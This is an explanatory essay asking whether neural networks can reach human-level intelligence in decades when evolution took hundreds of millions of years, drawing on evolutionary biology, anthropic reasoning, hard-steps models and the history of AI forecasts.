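# Whether Artificial Neural Networks Can Reach Human-Level Intelligence in Decades When Evolution Took Hundreds of Millions of Years

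## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training, not a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. People have long disagreed about whether such programs can match human intelligence, and how soon. One argument compares two spans of time. Evolution took roughly 600 million years to get from the first simple nervous systems to human beings, while research on artificial neural networks began in 1943, 83 years ago.

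People draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. Some think the networks are at an early stage and will reach human-level intelligence within a few more decades. Others argue that if evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, even acting on a whole planet of animals, engineers should not expect to succeed within a lifetime. Both conclusions assume that years measure either progress or difficulty, and it is not obvious that they do.

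### Natural selection and nerve cells

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences through their genes, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Genes that lead to more offspring then become more common. New differences come from mutations, which are errors in copying genes and arise whether or not they would be useful. Over many generations, small changes can add up to an eye or a brain. The process does not aim at intelligence. A better brain spreads only where its benefits for reproduction outweigh its drawbacks, such as the extra food it requires.

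A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes their strength, which is a large part of learning.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a very small nervous system, shows why the strengths matter. It avoids copper, but it will cross a copper barrier to reach food that smells strong enough. According to Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, neurons that respond to food smells suppress turning and excite cells that drive the worm forward, while neurons that respond to copper excite the cells that make it turn. The stronger push determines whether the worm moves forward or turns.

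Mutation and selection can change a circuit like that one over many generations, and learning can change it within one worm's life. The slow search that shapes a learner is the *outer loop*, and the learner's own learning is the *inner loop*. The comparison of 600 million years with 83 years is between two outer loops, evolution and the design work of researchers. Training a single network is an inner loop, and it takes weeks or months.

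### How an artificial network learns

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts developed the first artificial neural network in 1943 as a theory of how the nervous system processes information. They treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices can do simple calculations with true and false statements.

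A modern unit is barely more complicated. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Real neurons do much more, so the two kinds of network resemble each other only loosely. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) that a neuron is a specialised living cell, and that one neuron can release different mixtures of chemicals depending on how strongly and how long it fires.

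Units usually form layers, each feeding the next, and *deep learning* means training networks with many layers. The training method, *gradient descent*, calculates how each weight affects the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

An example network has one weight and no other parts. Given the input 2, it should output 3. The weight starts at 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The error is the square of the difference between the actual and correct outputs, (1 − 3)² = 4. By calculus, the slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight reduces the error. The update subtracts a small fraction of the slope, for example 0.05, so the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. A second step raises the weight to 1.14 and reduces the error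 to about 0.52. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, at which the output is exactly 3.

Selection could solve the same problem without calculus. Suppose we make three copies of the network, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their errors are 4.84, 4 and 3.24, so we keep the copy with 0.6, make slightly altered copies of it, and repeat. This works about as well as gradient descent for a single weight. With billions of weights, a random change could go in any of billions of directions, but gradient descent gets the slope in all of them from one calculation.

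What the network learns depends on where the error comes from. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage for a language model, the network predicts words in a huge body of mostly human-made text, and the text supplies the right answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the network tries actions, and those that earn a reward become more likely. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton compare how much a network can learn from different kinds of signal in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). A label that picks out one of N categories carries at most log₂N bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand categories. A reward also carries only a few bits. Text, sound and video carry far more, which is one reason reinforcement learning from scratch needs so many trials and developers of language models pretrain first.

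Nearly all large language models use the *transformer*, a network design from 2017. Its units can draw on different parts of the input depending on what the input contains. For example, when a translation program produces a word, it can draw on the matching words of the original sentence, wherever they appear.

### The two timelines

| Biological event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | more than 4.2 billion |
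| First nervous systems | about 600 million |
| First vertebrates | about 517 million |
| First primates | 79–70 million |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6.3–5.5 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | more than 300,000 |
| Writing | about 5,300 |

Some of these dates are much firmer than others. For the first cells, we have only an estimate of the latest they could have appeared. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates the last ancestor shared by all living cells to about 4.2 billion years ago. That organism already had about 2,600 proteins, so simpler cells must have come before it.

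The date of the first nervous systems matters most here, and it is also among the least certain. In an October 2026 review, Sinmez and colleagues put early neural systems in the late Ediacaran, which ended about 539 million years ago. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* implies an earlier date, because it places neurons in the common ancestor of jellyfish-like animals and animals with a left and a right side, two lines that split over 650 million years ago. The figure of "about 600 million" years is a compromise, and the difference does not affect the dispute.

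The table's vertebrate date is the age of the oldest vertebrate fossils. *The hagfish genome and the evolution of vertebrates* places these around 10 million years after a doubling of the genome some 527 million years ago. The primate date is a DNA-based estimate from *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks*. The chimpanzee date comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, and the date for our species comes from *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026).

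| Event in neural-network research | Year |
|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurons | 1943 |
| Perceptron, an early network that learned | 1958 |
| Backpropagation, a way to get the slope for every weight | 1986 |
| Deep network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest | 2012 |
| Transformer | 2017 |
| GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights | 2020 |
| Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 |
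| Comment in *Nature* argues that machines have general intelligence | 2026 |

The size of the contrast depends a lot on when one starts counting. Evolution took about seven million times as long as neural-network research has lasted if one counts from the first nervous systems, and closer to seventy thousand times as long if one counts from the split with chimpanzees. One could also start much earlier, because several parts of the neuron are older than any nervous system. Sinmez and colleagues note, for instance, that the voltage-gated channels that carry its electrical signals predate animals. Starting at 600 million years assumes that the neuron was the decisive invention and that all later evolution counts as work on intelligence, even though most of that time went to adapting animals to life as fish or as small, nocturnal creatures.

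### What counts as human-level

Much of the literature asks whether *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, will arrive, but the term has no agreed meaning. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites commentators who deny that AGI will ever arrive, as well as Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. These people may well disagree about what machines can do, but they may also just be using different definitions of AGI.

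*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", with a 10 percent chance by 2027. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. On the face of it, the two dates ought to be close, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. The survey is too old to tell us much about when AI will arrive, but it is good evidence that a change of wording can move a forecast by decades.

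Definitions of human-level intelligence differ in what they require and in which humans they use for comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences in definition. The definition in OpenAI's founding charter refers to most economically valuable work. A version common in expert surveys requires performing most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard.

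By some of these standards, the question is already out of date. In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). As Johnson summarises it for the University of California, their case uses three rising levels of evidence: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that language models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, since hardly any humans reach it. That last point seems right if the question is whether a machine is generally intelligent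 at all, but it does not settle whether the machine can do nearly everything that people can do, which is a stricter test.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more radical objection. It argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This is a good objection to a mathematical definition, but a weaker one to asking whether neural networks can reach human-level intelligence within decades. A term can be vague in some cases and still apply clearly to most. For example, the image classifier of 2012 clearly fell short of a human mind, even without an exact standard for "human-level".

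Here *human-level intelligence* means performing at least as well as humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that excels at mathematics but fails at some ordinary office job does not meet this standard. The standard does not require physical skill, consciousness, or any similarity to how a brain works. It also doesn't limit how much data or electricity a system can use to reach that level, though it does cover learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples, since that is itself a cognitive task.

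### Three positions

According to the view that neural networks only need time to mature, a few more decades of the same kind of research will close the remaining gap with human intelligence, through larger networks, better data and steady refinement of known methods. In its popular form, this view rests on little more than an analogy with growing up. A field's youth does not show how long its growth will take, or whether it will end in human-level intelligence. A serious argument for the view needs evidence of how fast the networks are improving and some reason to expect the improvement to continue.

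Those who think a search on evolution's scale is necessary argue that evolution tried out an enormous number of nervous systems, and that a much smaller search would not have found one like ours. The size of such a search is better measured in computation than in years, since a computer may do in an hour what took animals an age. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes four ways the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation that transformative AI would require. The smallest estimate is the computation one human brain does in a lifetime, and the largest is all the computation done by evolution. Cotra used the evolutionary figure as an upper bound, whereas the position at issue here treats it as roughly the amount needed.

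The remaining position is that neural networks lack some essential ingredient, so the time spent on them, past or future, doesn't matter. Bengio and colleagues held a mild form of this position in 2021. They wrote that scaling up would greatly improve the systems of the day but could not by itself fix certain fundamental deficiencies. Networks needed far more examples or trials than people do (they had poor *sample efficiency*), performed poorly when conditions changed, and were weak at tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps. The three expected to find the remedies within deep learning. Others believe that no neural network could ever have the missing ingredient.

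Needing a vast search and lacking an ingredient are different problems, although the last two positions both imply that more of the same will not be enough. Suppose the networks lack a learning rule that brains use. A neuroscientist might work it out next year, and then nobody would have to repeat evolution's search, or it might stay hidden for good. Either way, nobody could have predicted the outcome from the years or computation spent so far. Now suppose instead that every ingredient is already known and the difficulty is finding the right arrangement among an astronomical number of wrong ones. More computation then steadily improves the odds, and an estimate of the computation required, together with its price, serves as a rough forecast.

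Both claims could also be true, if the networks lack an ingredient that only a vast search would find. The evidence for each therefore has to be assessed separately. Cheaper computing counts against the claim that the search is out of reach, but it does not show that the networks have all the parts they need. Testing that would require looking at the particular abilities they are supposed to lack and seeing whether those abilities appear as the networks improve.

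## The argument that what evolution produced, engineers can produce

Many people who think about AI have been encouraged by the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, even though the time it took can look discouraging. Natural selection did this without a plan, so perhaps engineers, who can plan, can build something equally intelligent in far less time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs, whose common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerve cells. He also described clever behaviour in crows, whales and elephants. He wrote that such examples should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", much as birds and bats had shown that flight was possible.

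The "short order" part needed a separate argument. Moravec believed that AI researchers lacked computing power above all. He estimated that a research computer of the day was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision, and that electronics could close that gap within a decade. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that even a billion times more power might not be enough with the ideas then available. He also considered it a fallacy to favour neural networks because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every possible design.

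The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used two premises:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that human-level AI will exist before long, unless something stops people from building it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. "Human-level" here means at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the second premise by noting that evolution worked without intelligence or foresight, and that people, who have both, should in principle be much faster.

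A critic can object that evolution had help that engineers will lack, such as divine intervention, a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, and anyone who thinks evolution needed miracles or extraordinary luck has to reject the first. The change makes the argument clearer but leaves open how lucky evolution was.

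### Two versions of the argument

The argument can take two routes from evolution to engineering, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, treat separately. Their *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as a clue to how hard the problem is for anyone:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
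3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Premise 3 is partly about engineers, so facts about evolution alone cannot establish it. Some tasks are easier for people than for natural selection. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Other tasks are harder for people. Houseflies feed themselves and reproduce, and no engineer of the twentieth century built a machine that could do the same. We need evidence about the skill of AI researchers, such as their record so far, to know which kind of task intelligence is.

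Evolution's success matters most to people with moderate confidence in AI researchers, who think that engineers can probably match a blind search but don't assume they can solve every problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough confidence in these researchers doesn't need the evidence from evolution, because researchers that capable could solve even problems that natural selection can't. Someone with very little confidence in them will reject premise 3.

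The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* mostly avoids the question of engineers' skill. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches by selection, as in the earlier example of the one-weight network. If computers will soon be fast enough to repeat as much selection as our ancestors went through, engineers could produce intelligence by the same method as nature. But Shulman and Bostrom estimate that even another century of growth in computing power at the usual rate would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution, so the argument depends on finding ways to do it with far less computation.

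Both versions rely on premise 2, that intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce. If that premise is false, the algorithmic version is even weaker, because engineers might have to simulate life on a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds. Evolution's success on Earth does not show that human-level intelligence was easy to produce, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where evolution failed to produce it.

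Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly into brains like ours, and human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life. In the other, human-level intelligence requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion caused by evidence coming only from places where observers exist.

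Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, the use of echoes by bats and dolphins to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not that hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because intelligent observers would find intelligent life on their own planet however hard it was to evolve.

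The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

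According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Suppose the class contains everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The probability of heads is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), which is 100/101, or about 99 percent.

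Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Since tails creates a hundred times as many people, you should consider it a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of a hundred. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is 50 percent.

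In the case of evolution, civilisations take the place of the people. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that was easy or nearly impossible. The observation has the same probability in both cases, so it doesn't favour either. Someone who started with even odds should still have even odds, and premise 2 needs other support.

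Under the self-indication assumption, the same observation is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as if it evolves rarely, so the odds in favour of "easy" rise by that factor. Even if all the biological evidence favoured "hard" by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one for "easy". But the assumption does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. If intelligence usually appeared early, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took billions of years, and if it were very common, we might expect to see signs of aliens.

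Self-indication all but guarantees that blind evolution can produce intelligence without absurd luck, while under self-sampling the answer depends on the details of Earth's history. Few people will be comfortable drawing so strong a conclusion from an assumption about probability. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one gave that idea any chance to begin with. Chalmers has some sympathy for the assumption, but in a 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, behind an argument that people will be able to simulate a human brain. That caution seems wise, because a disputed principle of probability is too weak a basis for a forecast that no discovery in biology could change.

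### Intelligence on other branches

Under either assumption, clever animals on other branches of the tree of life are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once, in our own ancestors, but not that it evolved on other branches too. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits *convergent evolution*.

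The octopus is the most striking case. Our last common ancestor with it lived at least 560 million years ago, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems for their size, and they can remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. Moravec described a film in which an octopus faced a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl in various ways, returned to its den several times, and finally pulled the cork and ate the lobster.

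Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Several lineages have evolved from a worm's nervous system to memory, learning and tool use, so those steps probably did not take extraordinary luck. That removes one large group of reasons for thinking intelligence is hard to evolve. Moravec put great weight on such cases, but they support less than he hoped, because luck could still have been needed both to produce a worm's nervous system and to get from tool use to human intelligence.

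Luck could have played a part before the octopus and human lineages split. Shulman and Bostrom compare the case to eyes, which developed in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor. The wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had some rare, obscure feature of its neurons that made large brains possible later. Shulman and Bostrom also say that nervous systems evolved only once. If their origin took extraordinary luck, octopuses and humans both benefited from it, and we could not detect it by counting intelligent species.

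The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence could also have depended on luck, because no other species has made it. Animal brains may also work in ways that do not extend to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods do not carry over easily to other tasks, and the same might be true of the methods an octopus brain uses.

The absence of a second human-level species is ambiguous evidence about how hard such intelligence is to evolve. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many other species to extinction. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives and that our species may have eliminated the rest. Researchers still dispute whether humans caused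 the Neanderthals' extinction. In any case, the first species to reach human level might usually prevent a second from doing so, and it would then be alone even if the step was easy.

### Hard steps and the long wait

The timing of evolution offers another way to look for luck. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter noted the coincidence that intelligent life took nearly 5 billion years to appear on Earth, a time similar to the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. One would expect the two times to differ enormously, since nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the rate at which a star burns its fuel.

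If evolution typically needed far less than 10 billion years to produce intelligent beings, we should have appeared much earlier in the Sun's life. If it typically needed far more, most planets would never produce any, and the few successes would have to come before the star died, often late in its life. Our late arrival fits the idea that evolution typically takes far too long. Carter therefore concluded that the path to intelligence includes at least one *hard step*, which is necessary but unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

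On planets where a hard step happens in time, its difficulty has almost no effect on when it happens. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time L, and that a step has the same small chance of happening in every million years, with an average wait, T, much longer than L. The chance that the step happens while the planet is habitable is roughly L/T, so a larger T means that fewer planets succeed. On the rare planets that do, the step is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the habitable period, because the chance that it first happens in a given million years hardly changes from the beginning of the period to the end.

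If several hard steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance of finishing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ, where n is the number of steps. Among the planets that finish within the available time L, the average date of step number r is L × r/(n + 1), so the steps are evenly spaced on average. The formula does not include T, the average wait for a step. Suppose that L is 6 billion years, and that two steps have average waits of 100 billion and 100 trillion years. Only about two planets in a million complete both in time. On those planets, the average dates are 2 billion and 4 billion years, even though one step is a thousand times harder than the other. These dates would be the same if the harder step came first.

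The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates this with locks. A burglar must open five locks by trial and error, with average times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about burglars who finish within one hour. In Hanson's sample of a successful run, the three longest times are about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Nobody could tell from these times which lock normally takes 100 hours, and they would look much the same if that lock normally took a million years.

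If hard steps set the pace of evolution, the hundreds of millions of years it took are a poor measure of how difficult intelligence is to produce. Under Carter's assumptions, a billion-year wait before some innovation rules out a very easy step, but it is almost no help in judging difficulty beyond that. The step might normally take ten billion years or ten billion billion.

The timing is more informative about the number of hard steps. Carter first thought there were one or two. Later climate research suggested that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years, which shortens the habitable period, L, to about 6 billion years. If there are n hard steps, the last should come, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through L. We arrived about five sixths of the way through, and Carter revised his estimate to five or six steps. His candidates include the origin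 of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

Shulman and Bostrom draw a more useful conclusion from the same model, that a long run of lucky breaks in recent human evolution is improbable. Hard steps tend to lie hundreds of millions of years apart, so it is very unlikely that more than one has occurred in the 6 million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A single lucky break is still possible, though, and the model puts no limit on how unlikely it was.

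In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to quantify how strongly Earth's record favours hard steps. They considered the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude for each transition's average waiting time, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect. In their main four-step calculation, the probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence fell from 18 percent to 0.03 percent.

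The second figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates can rule out very short waits but can't distinguish long waits from absurdly long ones, so the probability given to absurdly long waits depends on the upper limit assumed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. In their three-step version, the upper limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years before there was even a 10 percent probability that a planet's chance of developing intelligence was better than one in ten. They consider a limit that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. They also report that the self-indication assumption would reverse their result, and that a second independent origin of any one transition would show that it is not fantastically rare.

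Mills and colleagues question whether there are any hard steps. Carter saw no particular reason why evolution should have been delayed for billions of years, but they think Earth's geological history explains the delay. People can live long-term only where the air has at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91 percent of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. On their view, each major evolutionary innovation appeared once the planet became suitable for it.

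They also dispute the assumption that an innovation must be improbable if it happened only once. Earlier examples may have died out without a trace, or the first species to succeed may have left no room for others. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the ability to photosynthesise directly from bacteria only once, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

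The disagreement is mainly about what caused oxygen to rise. Because living things produced the oxygen, Carter's 2007 paper treats its rise as a hard step or the consequence of one. Mills and colleagues think the rise may have been inevitable once photosynthesis began, although they accept that an improbable rise would bring back a geological version of the hard-steps model. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added an oxygen delay to their own model, fast evolution became more plausible, but extremely slow rates were still possible. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and they suggest looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars, where oxygen should be common if they are right.

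We don't need those observations to consider the question about AI, because on either account we can't infer how hard intelligence is to build from the number of years evolution took. If Carter is right, the total time is weak evidence of how hard each step was. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the delay was due to a lack of breathable air, which computers don't need.

Most of the proposed hard steps are also irrelevant to engineers. Mills and colleagues examine five candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers who already have computers don't need to repeat the first four. Even if animals evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, that wouldn't make AI any harder to build. Luck in the origin of neurons, or in the final steps to human intelligence, would be a bigger problem for the argument,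 and the evidence from other animals is weakest on those two points.

### Possible, but when?

The selection effect casts doubt on the claim that intelligence was easy to evolve, but not on the claim that it is possible. Intelligence only had to evolve once to show that, even if it did so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Unless evolution had supernatural help, physical matter can form a system with human-level intelligence, and a process without foresight can produce one.

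That result is real but weaker than people sometimes think, because the system that succeeded was a network of living cells. To conclude that an artificial neural network can do the same, one must also assume that its much simpler units can reproduce whatever matters in those cells. Chalmers's argument does not settle this, since he allows that the machine might need to use a physical process that ordinary computers do not.

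The argument also gives no way to calculate a date. Even if we knew that human-level intelligence evolves on every planet with life, we would not know whether engineers needed ten more years or a thousand, because that depends on their methods, their computers and the number of people working on the problem. Chalmers's "within centuries" was a stipulation. His own estimate in 2010 was that the odds of human-level AI before 2100 were somewhat better than even, which reflected his view that researchers were still far from finding the right algorithms.

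Moravec's predictions show the same thing. In 1976 he thought the hardware gap could close within a decade. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines with enough power would arrive in the 2020s. Between the two predictions, he revised his estimate of the computing power required and of when people would be able to buy it, while the evidence from octopuses and crows stayed the same.

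## Whether years of evolution measure how hard intelligence is to build

The time evolution took to produce human-level intelligence measures only how fast natural selection works. It doesn't show that intelligence must be hard to build, because engineers use other methods. This would be true even if we knew exactly how long natural selection needs on a suitable planet. The late rise of oxygen and the observation selection effect also give some reason to distrust years as a measure of difficulty.

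Near the start of AI research, the mathematician Alan Turing compared writing an intelligent program by hand with teaching one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a program that could pass for a human in a written conversation. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could have written that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and then teaching it.

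The first child program would probably learn badly, so the researcher would have to change it and try again. Turing pointed out that this resembles evolution. The program's structure corresponds to an animal's genes, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the researcher's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because survival is a slow way to find out which variant is better, and because mutations are random, whereas a researcher who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

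Both reasons apply fairly well to neural networks. Researchers can run the same test on many versions of a network within days, while in nature the animal with the better brain may die of an infection. Researchers often can't explain why a network fails, and Turing expected people who taught machines to know little about what went on inside them. But gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight, so training can correct a fault even if nobody understands it.

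### The forecast about flying machines

On 9 October 1903, the *New York Times* used the pace of evolution to forecast how long engineers would need to build a working flying machine. Its editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, appeared two days after a machine designed by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River at its launch. The anonymous author supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, and estimated that human engineers would need "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial, according to *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from EAA, an American association of aviation enthusiasts.

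The editorial assumed that engineers would need a thousand times as long as evolution, which is an odder mistake than assuming they work at the same speed. Its reason was that engineers work with passive materials, while a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can. But a bird's efforts do not change the genes it passes on. The editorial also greatly underestimated how long flight took to evolve, which was millions of years. With a realistic figure, the same reasoning would have put the aeroplane billions of years away.

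A forecaster at the time could have ignored the history of birds, because much better evidence was available. According to the EAA article, an unmanned model flew under its own power in 1848, and a glider carried a ten-year-old boy the following year. By the 1890s, Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute were regularly making controlled glider flights. Engineers had not yet combined power, control and a pilot in one machine, but they had achieved each one separately.

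Flight is also a favourable example for optimists, because experts have been just as wrong about technologies they expected soon. The editorial shows that a forecast based on evolutionary time can be wildly wrong, but not whether such a forecast would be too long or too short for intelligence.

### Why selection is slow

Evolution was slow for several reasons unrelated to how hard intelligence is to build. Selection acts on whole animals, which also have to resist parasites, digest their food and attract mates. If a mutation slightly improves memory in an animal with a weak immune system, the animal may die before passing it on. An engineer can keep an improvement to memory and discard the rest of the design.

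The pace of selection also depends on how long animals take to grow up and breed. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, argues that generations are the natural time scale for selection. A million years contains about 40,000 generations if each lasts 25 years, but a million if each lasts one year. The same number of years can therefore contain very different amounts of evolution.

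Most of what an animal learns is also lost when it dies. In his 1998 paper on computer hardware, Moravec contrasted this with speech-recognition programs. Developers had trained these programs over months or years, but every customer's copy came fully trained. Animals can teach one another, and humans do so extensively, but no animal can copy its trained brain into its young.

### How much information selection can add

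Biologists have tried to measure in *bits* how much selection can accomplish in a generation. One bit is the information needed to cut the number of possibilities in half. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a simple example. If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays the same size, only two of the children can go on to breed. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, or three bits of selection.

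The geneticist Motoo Kimura had worked out a version of this limit decades earlier. Suppose one animal in eight carries a better variant of some gene, and the carriers' share doubles every generation, from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, and then to the whole population. A random draw from the starting population would have picked that variant with probability 1/8, so selection has added three bits in three generations. Doubling the share so quickly requires many of the other animals to leave no offspring, and a species can survive only a limited number of such failures.

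Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, showed that the information gained is proportional to this loss of fitness. His estimate of the usual loss implies a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago, which is roughly 12 megabytes, the size of a few photographs.

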